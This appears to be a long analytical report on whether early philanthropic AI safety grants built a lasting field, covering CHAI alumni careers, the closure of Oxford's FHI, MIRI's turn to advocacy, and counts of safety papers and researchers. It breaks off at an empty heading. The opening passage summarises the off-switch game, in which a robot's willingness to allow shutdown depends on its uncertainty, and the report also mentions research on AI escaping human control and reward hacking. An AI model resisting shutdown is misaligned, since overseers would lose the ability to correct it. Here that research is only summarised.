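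If the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 on average, and waiting for a person who would stop a bad action is worth 6. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. The incentive to leave the off switch alone therefore comes from the robot's uncertainty, and it weakens if people often press the switch by mistake. This gave Russell's group a simple formal result that students could extend, and Hadfield-Menell later joined the faculty at MIT.

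Of all the grantees and students, he is perhaps the most likely to have changed direction because of funded work. He was already at Berkeley, he began the safety work under Russell, who had a grant for exactly that subject, and FLI lists the resulting paper. But Russell's own interest was partly responsible, and a determined professor can usually find money for one student without such a grant.

Rohin Shah began a Berkeley doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the same subject as Ouyang's. By the time he joined the centre in his fourth year, he had already decided that building safe AI was important. The centre gave him supervisors and colleagues, so he could change subject without leaving his university or starting again. Researchers in his position in 2013 would have had few places to go. Shah now works on safety at Google DeepMind.

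Fourteen doctoral students and postdocs on the centre's alumni list belong to its early years, if one includes everybody who started by 2018 and Daniel Filan, whose entry has no dates. Their latest listed posts divide as follows:

| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 4 (29%) | Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Karthika Mohan (Oregon State), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
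| Companies | 6 (43%) | Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
| Non-profits | 4 (29%) | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Filan (MATS) |

Of the six at companies, Shah is on a safety team and Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team. Kurutach went to a self-driving car company, and the work of the other three is harder to classify. All four at non-profits work for organisations devoted to AI safety. Including Hadfield-Menell, safety is clearly the main work of seven of the 14.

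A broader definition would add several more. Mohan, who came to Russell's group in 2017 after a doctorate on causal inference, lists AI safety as one of three interests. Fisac and Sadigh work on robots that behave safely around people, and Milli studies how to give recommendation systems goals that benefit society. Half of the listed alumni count under a narrow definition and perhaps three-quarters under a broad one, a high share for an academic group whose students could have gone almost anywhere in AI. The list probably overstates the share a little, since a group has no particular reason to advertise alumni who moved on to other work, and some entries are years out of date.

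The centre did not bring all 14 of them to Berkeley. Five started before 2016, and three more started in 2016 and would normally have accepted their places before the centre announced its grant that August. Among the seven in the narrow count, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Gates were already there or on their way, while Gleave, Toyer and Hendrycks arrived in 2017 or 2018. So the centre seems to have given students already at Berkeley a route into AI safety and newcomers a place to study it.

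Gates is an example of how the first way could work. Gates came to Berkeley in 2016 to study human social reasoning under Griffiths, helped with a follow-up to Hadfield-Menell's game, and later joined FAR AI, a research non-profit that Gleave, another student from the centre, founded after starting his doctorate in 2017. A lasting field needs this sort of self-sustaining recruitment, although FAR AI itself still needs funding.

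Some of the others became interested in AI safety through other routes. Steven Wang, a research engineer at the centre from 2018 to 2021, became interested after reading the career guide published by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation. Filan had worked on the dangers of self-modifying AI in Australia in 2016. The centre was useful to people like them because it offered a job or a degree. Open Philanthropy, the first funder, also paid for Milli's postdoctoral work after Berkeley through an early-career grant.

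### People around the grants

Counting only project leaders and students leaves out people who attended the workshops or sat on the panel. In June 2016 MIRI and Bostrom's institute ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which FLI lists among the events it funded. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. Filan went to four of the workshops while still at the Australian National University. He then did a doctorate under Russell and now helps run MATS, which trains new safety researchers. His career has therefore involved FLI's money, Open Philanthropy's money and a later training programme, though his interest came before all three.

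Jan Leike, then at Bostrom's institute, attended two of the same workshops. FLI's publication list includes a 2016 paper he led on how AI agents can reason about one another. He went to DeepMind, where he helped develop learning from human preferences, then helped to lead alignment research at OpenAI, where he was one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, and later at Anthropic. Leike never led an FLI project, so a count restricted to the 37 leaves out one of the strongest links between the round and the companies. But this link is weak evidence that the round shaped his career, because he had already moved to Oxford to study AI risk and was likely to continue.

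Dario Amodei, who reviewed proposals for the round, later went from Google Brain to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. He already knew the subject well in early 2015, so his career is weak evidence that the grants built a lasting field.

Daniel Dewey was helping FLI run the competition, and Open Philanthropy thought its grant might have benefited his relationship with its own Howie Lempel, though it was not confident. By April 2017 Dewey was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, a few months before the grants to Mila and Stanford. If the round helped Open Philanthropy find him, it influenced where much more money went afterwards.

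Dragan had helped teach Russell's course about 18 months before Open Philanthropy funded her and Sergey Levine in October 2017. Her interest came before that grant, but perhaps not before FLI's money reached Berkeley. By 2025 she was helping to lead safety work at Google DeepMind, where Shah, who came from the same Berkeley centre, also had a senior safety role.

Unlike most grantees, Yoshua Bengio was at first openly sceptical of the risks. He accepted Open Philanthropy's money in 2017 and became a prominent voice on the risks only years later. The grant may have made him more familiar with the arguments, but it is hard to credit it with changing his mind, even though the timing fits. AI improved enormously in those years, and as a leading deep learning researcher, he had more reason than most to notice.

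## Which funded groups survived

People can keep working on a subject after the group that hired them has closed, so their careers are only partial evidence of whether the field lasted. Among the main recipients other than OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) has closed and MIRI has largely given up the research it was known for. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is still open, but most of its money has come from its first funder.

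Survival can mean that an organisation stays open, that its research continues, or that its people take the work to new organisations. Counting only the organisations that are still open would make MIRI a success and FHI a failure, which would be misleading in both cases.

### How Oxford closed FHI

FHI won the largest award in FLI's 2015 round but had to share it. FLI listed $1.5 million under Bostrom's name. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the award as £1 million for a joint centre between FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It is unclear how the two divided the money. In the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers, says that FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the round. That figure probably counts the whole joint centre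 plus smaller awards to people such as Owain Evans, so it is best read as an upper limit on FHI's share.

The grant enlarged FHI, which was already ten years old. Bostrom had started it in 2005 with three years' money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. When money was short in the early years, its staff sometimes researched topics they thought less important to bring in money. By early 2017 FHI was spending about £1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy noted that most of FHI's income came from academic grants. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million that year. In 2018 it gave FHI £13.3 million, enough for about thirteen years at the 2017 rate of spending.

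FHI never spent a large part of the money. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze its fundraising and hiring. The faculty occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze, but researchers left faster than FHI could replace them. By June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017, down from a peak of about 40 just before the pandemic. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

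Open Philanthropy intended part of its 2017 grant to give FHI about a year's reserves so that it could offer jobs without waiting for the next grant, but in the end FHI had the money and was not allowed to use it.

Sandberg mainly blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's administrators joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also faults FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, making serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and keeping an informal structure that no longer suited its size.

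Ough's journalistic account, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, is more critical of the institute. It describes staff who irritated the university by using Gmail, travelling without risk assessments and forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, thought the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". A deeper problem was that the faculty judged people by papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI had grown larger than the faculty itself and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

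Bostrom's leadership style made this worse. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2017 that much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom personally and that he gave junior researchers little guidance. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's two-year programme for young researchers, resigned. He wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

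FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. According to former staff, this was badly received. Staff also discussed moving to the physics faculty, appointing a separate chief executive, and leaving Oxford altogether, but many valued the Oxford name too much to give it up.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Oxford suspended him, then concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have started the decline, but it probably didn't help the rescue talks.

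The Global Priorities Institute, another young group in the same Oxford faculty that worked on very broad questions, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. He thought it less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Its survival makes it hard to blame FHI's closure entirely on the faculty's rules.

### What FHI left behind

FHI's most successful offshoot left before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which studies how governments, companies and international bodies should manage powerful AI. It grew into FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg considers GovAI one of the leading institutions in its subject, though he is praising former colleagues. Because it could hire freely, it clearly had better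 prospects than FHI.

FLI's largest grant helped to build up FHI, the institute where GovAI began, but this does not show that it paid for GovAI. The grant funded a centre on AI strategy and policy, which opened in 2016, and GovAI followed at the same institute a year later. By then FHI also had a €2 million grant from the European Research Council, for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty, and the first of Open Philanthropy's large gifts.

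Individual researchers also continued some of FHI's research elsewhere. Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at FHI, moved to AI governance work at the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university. Michael Cohen, one of the FHI staff who had spoken to the British Parliament, is listed as a research fellow at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he studies how advanced AI systems might escape human control.

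Oxford continued to support work on the subject after FHI closed. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records that, less than a year after the closure, Open Philanthropy gave the university £4.25 million over four years for a technical programme within the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. The programme supports postgraduates, postdocs and visiting faculty. Oxford accepted this money from FHI's main donor for a subject FHI had helped to found, which suggests that the university objected to the institute rather than to the topic or the donor.

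### MIRI changes its mind

MIRI's problem was that its staff lost faith in their own research programme. As an independent charity, it had no faculty that could freeze its hiring.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded a MIRI project led by Benja Fallenstein on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. According to FLI's summary, the project planned to build toy models, which are deliberately simple mathematical versions of the safety problems that a very capable system might raise. Open Philanthropy had doubts about this sort of work, but it supported MIRI more generally with grants totaling $4.25 million in 2016 and 2017.

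In 2024 MIRI announced that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down such development worldwide.

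Replying to a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that MIRI had a new Technical Governance Team and still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people hired for technical skill and optimism about solving alignment could become campaigners. Another admired MIRI, an original alignment group, for having the humility to conclude that its research was no longer the best use of its time.

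Whether the grants to MIRI succeeded depends on what they were for. If Open Philanthropy wanted to keep a few people working full time on a neglected problem, as it said in 2016, MIRI did that for years. If it hoped to start a line of mathematical research that others would carry on, the result looks poor, since MIRI now spends most of its effort elsewhere. The systems that people now worry about came from deep learning, which had little place in MIRI's work. MIRI gives a different reason for its change of direction, that time is running out, but the two are connected, because theory that might take decades is unlikely to help if the dangerous systems arrive first.

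MIRI has survived for a long time, but its future funding is also uncertain. At the end of 2024 it had about two years of reserves and was unsure who would fund it afterwards, according to a summary attached to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*. On that estimate, the reserves would run out around the end of 2026.

### The Berkeley centre

The Center for Human-Compatible AI comes closest to what Open Philanthropy hoped for. When it opened in 2016, Stuart Russell thought it could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.1 million a year. Russell already had roughly $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but most of that money was already allocated or soon would be. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and Open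 Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

The funder gave a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy renewed the centre's funding in 2021 so that it could expand its research and train more students. But the new rate of $2.4 million a year was about a third of the budget Russell had once imagined.

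Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, counted 32 papers by the centre's student researchers over the previous twelve months, along with three new postdocs and two new graduate students. In one project, researchers found a simple strategy that beats Go programs far stronger than any human player, even though no person would fall for it. Adam Gleave, one of the centre's students, and Sergey Levine, whom Open Philanthropy had funded separately in 2017, were among the co-authors. The result mattered for safety because it showed that a system can perform very well in ordinary use and still fail badly when an opponent looks for its weaknesses.

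In June 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) held its tenth annual workshop, at Asilomar in California, and planned to invite about 250 people. The 2023 workshop, its largest up to then, drew just over 200. The call for posters listed language model safety and interpretability alongside the centre's older interests, such as mathematical proofs of safety and machines that learn what people want. This mix suggests that the programme has kept up with the technology and kept its original ideas.

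It is harder to say how many people work there now. Russell is still director, and the centre's staff list names ten faculty members, including two more recent arrivals at Berkeley, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang. But parts of the list are badly out of date. One psychologist's entry still lists a July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Several others work at universities other than Berkeley, and Pierson and Chang mostly study health, inequality and human behaviour. The faculty list is therefore weak evidence that someone could take over from Russell if he left.

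### The smaller recipients

FLI's smaller awards could not sustain an organisation for long, and FLI's reviewers did not intend them to. Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers told finalists that proposals for under $100,000 were more likely to win. It makes more sense to judge such small grants by whether the research continued than by whether they kept a group running.

AI Impacts does well by that measure. The Future of Life Institute described Katja Grace's project as a study of when AI might be able to do almost anything a human can, and what would follow. She and several FHI researchers asked AI experts about this in a much-cited 2017 survey. The experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction. Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, seven years after the FLI money was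 due to run out. Sandberg notes that the expected dates moved closer each time. Grace had started AI Impacts and was already running it when FLI paid her in 2015, although Ough includes it among the things that began at FHI.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, is harder to judge. FLI funded one of its leaders, Seth Baum, to model how people might build a superintelligent machine and what could go wrong. Baum planned to use fault trees, which engineers use to study accidents by working backwards from a disaster through the events that would have to happen first. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds such a machine and a 20 per cent chance that its safeguards then fail, and disaster requires both. The chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, and safeguards that fail half as often would cut it to 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and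 finding defensible ones is the hard part. Baum also planned to add government decisions to the model, such as a rule requiring safeguards, to see which would help most.

In 2019 Baum was first author of a paper on the long-term future of civilisation, with two FHI researchers and several others, so he was still active in the wider subject after an FLI grant would have ended. The paper is weak evidence that the modelling of AI risk led to further work, because its topic was much broader and Anders Sandberg traces the paper to a visiting post he held in Gothenburg.

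Open Philanthropy paid only for safety projects at Mila, and these were due to end in 2021. Mila had plenty of other reasons to exist, so its survival is not evidence of whether the grants worked. Yoshua Bengio's own concern about AI risk has lasted most visibly, but the grants may have contributed little to it.

The same caution applies to the other university laboratories. Anca Dragan's group at Berkeley would exist without safety funding, since robots that work around people are a large research subject in their own right. But Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records that the funder gave her laboratory another $775,000 in February 2025, more than seven years after the first grant.

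### What decided survival

The three main groups differed in several ways at once:

| Group | Later money | Home | Research | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018 | A philosophy faculty | Strategy and governance, with some machine learning | Closed in 2024; its governance team left in 2021 and continues as GovAI |
| MIRI | About two years' reserves at the end of 2024 | Independent charity | Mathematical theory, with little use of deep learning | Turned mainly to advocacy in 2024 |
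| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Nearly $12 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 | Berkeley's AI laboratory | Learning human goals, later also language models | Open in 2026 |

Three cases are too few to isolate a cause, but money alone did not decide which groups survived. FHI had more than it could spend. During the pandemic, a donor offered to fund the expansion of FHI's COVID-19 infection forecasts to the whole world. The university found the grant too awkward to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. Money probably was decisive at Berkeley, where Russell would not have launched the centre without it.

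The type of department that housed a group seems to have mattered more than university affiliation itself. Russell's centre is part of an AI laboratory, where its students' papers count as ordinary computer science. FHI's programmers and biosecurity specialists worked in a philosophy faculty. Open Philanthropy expected an academic centre to make safety an established part of machine learning, but that reasoning applied much less to an institute in a philosophy faculty.

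The Berkeley centre also had help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that can hire people and buy things for it. Open Philanthropy paid BERI $705,000 for work with the centre, including a year's support for machine learning researchers hired by BERI. It paid another $1,126,160 towards a computing cluster and someone part time to run it. BERI also employs Russell's assistant. Donors can therefore pay for some of what the centre needs without putting every purchase and appointment through the university.

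A secure leader also helps, though less than one might think. Russell holds a named chair and used to run his department, so Berkeley would find it difficult to treat his centre as temporary. Bostrom was famous, but most of his staff had contracts of two or three years, and FHI extended only about 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends the short contracts because they let FHI take chances on unusual people. But they also made FHI easy to close, because the faculty could stop renewing them.

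How well a group's work fitted with deep learning explains what happened to MIRI better than what happened to FHI. FHI closed even though it had people doing practical work on machine learning by the late 2010s, and Evans helped to create a test of whether language models answer truthfully that major developers still used in 2024. Russell was not enthusiastic about deep learning. In his 2023 report, he complains that a trained neural network works "according to unknown principles" and that all such systems show severe weaknesses. But his students could study those weaknesses in real systems and publish the results in leading machine learning venues. A centre can do well while disagreeing with the dominant method, provided its members work on that method.

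### Living on one donor

The Berkeley centre's record would be stronger evidence of a lasting field if the centre had depended less on one funder, Open Philanthropy. By June 2022 it had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave 95 per cent of that total. The list leaves out research grants that Russell held in his own name, such as Leverhulme's, so the true share is somewhat lower.

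The two smaller donors had close ties to the first, Open Philanthropy. Effective Altruism Funds belongs to the same movement as many of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher who works part time at the Berkeley centre, also supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund and BERI. The people behind the three donors know one another well, so the funding may be less diverse than the list of donors suggests.

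Open Philanthropy's share may also be larger than a list of direct grants suggests, because some of its support for the centre goes to BERI, a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records $500,000 for interns at the centre, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* shows that the funder had raised this to $1,050,000 by May 2025. The internships, the computing cluster and the earlier BERI grant together add about $2.9 million.

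Relying on one donor is not a sign of bad work. A funder that knows a centre well and likes its results has good reason to renew, and Russell could recruit better with five years' money than with one. But a renewal shows only that the original funder still approves, not whether a university, a government or an unrelated donor would pay for the work.

FHI might have found another large donor in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give away a great deal of money, and FHI staff were among those who flew to the Bahamas to meet him, but his business collapsed later that year. A second donor from the same circle would have increased FHI's funding but done little to protect it from a scandal that affected the whole circle.

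Money with no tie to the early funders is better evidence of independence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced in December that Leverhulme had given Cambridge just over $15 million, more than twice FLI's entire round, for a ten-year Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with Bostrom and Russell leading its branches at Oxford and Berkeley. CSER developed the proposal, and the announcement came only five months after FLI named its winners, too soon for the winners' research to have influenced the grant. So a traditional foundation was willing to support long-term questions about AI early on, although the new centre's subject was broader than safety.

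Government money has come more slowly. In October 2022, six years after it opened, the Berkeley centre held its first government-funded workshop, a weekend for 51 people paid for by the National Science Foundation. The sums are now much larger in Britain, where a £59 million programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, includes nine teams working on mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe. Two of the teams are led from Oxford, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) names computer science professors Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker as leaders of one. This money would continue even if Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, stopped funding the field. But it went to computer scientists with their own research traditions, and it did not save the groups that the early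 grants had supported.

The Berkeley centre's five-year renewal was due to end around 2026. Another large grant from Coefficient Giving, its first funder, would keep the centre open but just as dependent on that funder. A substantial contribution from Berkeley or the National Science Foundation would be much better evidence that the centre can survive without Coefficient Giving.

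## How research and staffing grew, and who accounts for the growth

By 2026 most AI safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences came from researchers with no visible tie to a safety organisation or to the field's funders. So the field no longer depends mainly on its first donors, at least for publications. But those donors may also have played no part in the growth among researchers they never reached.

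The amount of growth depends on what one counts. The number of safety papers at three big conferences grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026. In a broader count, which stops in 2023, safety stayed at about 2 per cent of AI research. Staff numbers also rose, but much more slowly than conference papers.

### The years before 2019

For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic databases for papers published up to 2019. They covered eleven topics, from AI policy to adversarial robustness (how well a system copes with inputs designed to fool it), and adjusted their searches until about 90 per cent of sampled results were relevant. They found that research had increased significantly since 2015, the year FLI named its grantees.

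The early grants can't have produced most of that increase, although the dates match. Interpretability contributed more to the increase than any other topic, and one of the searches for interpretability papers included any paper that mentioned "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence". More than 3,000 papers had machine learning as a keyword, about 1,000 had decision trees, and about 900 had fuzzy systems, an older technique for reasoning with vague categories. By comparison, FLI's list of its grantees' early publications has 43 entries. Juric and colleagues thought that near-term uses of AI, in areas such as transport, medicine and robotics, were driving growth in the fastest-growing topics.

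Work closer to the founders' concerns was much rarer. Value alignment, which studies how to give AI systems human values, was growing quickly "from relative obscurity". Reward hacking and the question of whether an AI system will let people interrupt it got little attention. There was little work on AI policy until 2018. The searches missed some of this research, because much of it appeared only as preprints or blog posts and MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work.

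Even counting online posts, the field, narrowly defined, was still publishing very little in 2017, two years after FLI's first awards. The discussion under Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) mentions a tally of preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, with fewer than 20 in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022.

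### Papers at three conferences

The steepest growth came later. A project published in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICML, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICLR had accepted since 2019. All three conferences reject most submissions. The model assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety here means mainly work on advanced models and misalignment, so the count leaves out much of what Juric and colleagues included.

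| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Some of this growth reflects the growth of the conferences, which accepted 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019 (11,979, up from 2,701), even with one of the three missing from the 2026 count. If safety's share had stayed the same, its 9 papers would have grown to about 40. They grew to 999, which is 111 times as many. The larger conferences account for a factor of 4.4 and safety's rising share for a factor of 25.

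Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, because two or three borderline cases would change the result a lot. Combining 2019 to 2022 gives a larger baseline of 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7 per cent. At that share, 2026 would have had about 85 safety papers. The actual total is almost twelve times as high, so on either baseline, the growth of the conferences explains only a small part of the increase in safety papers.

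The largest proportional jump after 2020 came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers at the conferences rose from 101 to 370. The conferences accepted about a third more papers overall that year, and growth at that rate would have produced only about 136 safety papers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which counts preprints containing safety-related phrases, shows the surge starting a year earlier, with 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024. Preprints go online without waiting for peer review, so new interest should appear there first. This timing fits a reaction to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, better than a delayed effect of grants that had ended by 2021.

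Silva (2026) did a similar exercise in *Whose Safety?* to argue that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people. The paper covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), with the same sudden jump between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. This is only partial confirmation, because well over half of the papers come from the same three conferences and both projects used DeepSeek language models to sort papers.

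Silva tested the sorting with a model from a different family, which agreed with the original model 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged in the ethics or safety classes. The two models agreed less often on whether that concern was central to the paper or a side note. A person reviewed 131 disagreements and found the original label right in 96. Errors at that rate could raise or lower the totals, but they could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise in safety's share.

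Relabelling is harder to rule out. Both projects classified papers by their titles and abstracts, so they measured how authors described their work. Someone who would have described a paper as "robustness" research in 2019 might well have described it as "safety" research in 2025, when the subject was fashionable. Silva's method removes papers that mention safety only in passing, which cut the first selection by almost a third. It wouldn't remove a paper if the author had rewritten the whole abstract around safety.

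### A much broader count

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts all research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects. That includes robustness, explanation, bias, testing and alignment. ETO staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used it to choose simple rules, such as keyword tests. They applied these rules to label many more articles, then trained a model on those labels to sort all the English-language AI research in ETO's database.

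ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 AI safety articles from between 2018 and 2023. AI safety research grew by 312 per cent over that period but still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, growth of 315 per cent, and the same 2 per cent share.

By this definition, safety research roughly quadrupled in five years, but AI research as a whole grew at a similar rate. The calculation that gave 959 extra papers at the conferences therefore gives few or no extra papers here. ETO's figures stop just before the 2024 jump, and the 2 per cent figure is rounded, so safety's share could have risen modestly. But safety's share at the conferences had already more than quadrupled by 2023, and there is no rise of that size in ETO's data.

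The broad definition explains much of this. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, has 93 articles in ETO's *AI safety*, which puts it among the ten companies that publish the most AI safety research. But ETO leaves out research agendas and most work on public policy, so several of FLI's 37 projects would probably not count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not either, since its main contribution was a list of questions for others to work on.

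In ETO's newest figures, for 2019 to 2024, American output of articles rose by 66 per cent, the slowest growth of the ten leading countries. British output rose by 119 per cent, Chinese by 365 per cent and Indian by 1,481 per cent. The early grants went mostly to the United States and Britain, so growth on this definition was fastest in countries that received few of them. American researchers started from a much higher base, however, and still wrote the most articles (11,829, against 6,772 from China) and 30 per cent of the most cited ones.

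ETO's *Documentation* warns that the data cover only public research in English, and that some articles don't record where their authors work. These gaps matter most for China. The American share of all articles fell from 40 per cent in the edition whose data ended in 2022 to 21 per cent in the latest one. The two editions share four of their six years, so a real fall of that size is hard to believe. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improvements to the data on authors' employers, which may explain part of the drop.

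ETO isn't entirely separate from the funders either. It is part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Open Philanthropy put $55 million into founding CSET in 2019, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. But if anything, ETO's flat 2 per cent makes the safety funders' results look weaker than the other counts do.

### Counting people

McAleese has made the best-known estimates of how many people work in AI safety. He counts full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each spend half the week on safety count as one. In 2022 he estimated 300 FTE in technical research and 100 in other work such as governance. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 technical and 500 other FTE, 1,100 in total.

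This is the same rough count that put about one in seven technical researchers at the three big AI companies, and its estimates can be too high or too low. It listed 10 technical FTE at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there estimated about 18. It listed 25 non-technical FTE at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the most advanced AI.

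McAleese's graphs show slow growth until about 2020 and fast growth after that. The early figures are unreliable because, for simplicity, he assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as it did in 2025. This assumption puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started, and about 50 technical FTE in the whole field in 2015. A commenter who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most for the field, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

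The curve actually shows when today's organisations began. About four-fifths of the technical staff on his 2025 list work at organisations that started in 2020 or later, when most of the early grants had ended or were about to. Other estimates suggest the field was small before then. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought there were about 30 full-time technical researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022. A news article put the number at about 50 in 2020.

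The rise from 400 to 1,100 partly reflects better searching. McAleese included more organisations in 2025, some of which already existed in 2022. One commenter pointed out that he had always revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true current total might likewise be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his estimate.

The count also leaves out safety work at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety groups. A university researcher who splits the week evenly between new alignment methods and ordinary language model research wouldn't be counted, and neither would many researchers in China. McAleese acknowledged this and described his number as a stand-in for the size of the field. The number is a better measure of the community the early funders wanted to build than of everyone who works on safety.

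### Why the measures disagree

The counts with figures for both 2022 and 2025 give very different rates of growth:

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR | 48 | 744 | 15.5 |
| Preprints with safety-related phrases | 427 | 3,813 | 8.9 |
| All safety staff (FTE) | 400 | 1,100 | 2.8 |
| Technical safety staff (FTE) | 300 | 600 | 2 |

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AI safety, which CSET calls a "fuzzy catch-all". Roytburg and Miller's earlier classification used a wider definition than Silva's, including robustness and verification. Only 27 per cent of the papers they had labelled as safety were also safety papers under Silva's narrower definition. Silva classified most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

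ETO's definition also includes a lot of older work, so its count began with thousands of articles, while the conference count began with nine. Adding a thousand papers to each would therefore produce a far larger percentage increase in the conference count.

Technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while conference papers multiplied by more than fifteen. If the people on McAleese's list had written all of those papers, they would have had to publish almost eight times as many conference papers per person. Some increase is plausible, since safety researchers used to put more of their work on blogs and now have better reasons to submit it to conferences. But it is much more likely that people outside his list wrote most of the new papers.

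### Who wrote the new papers

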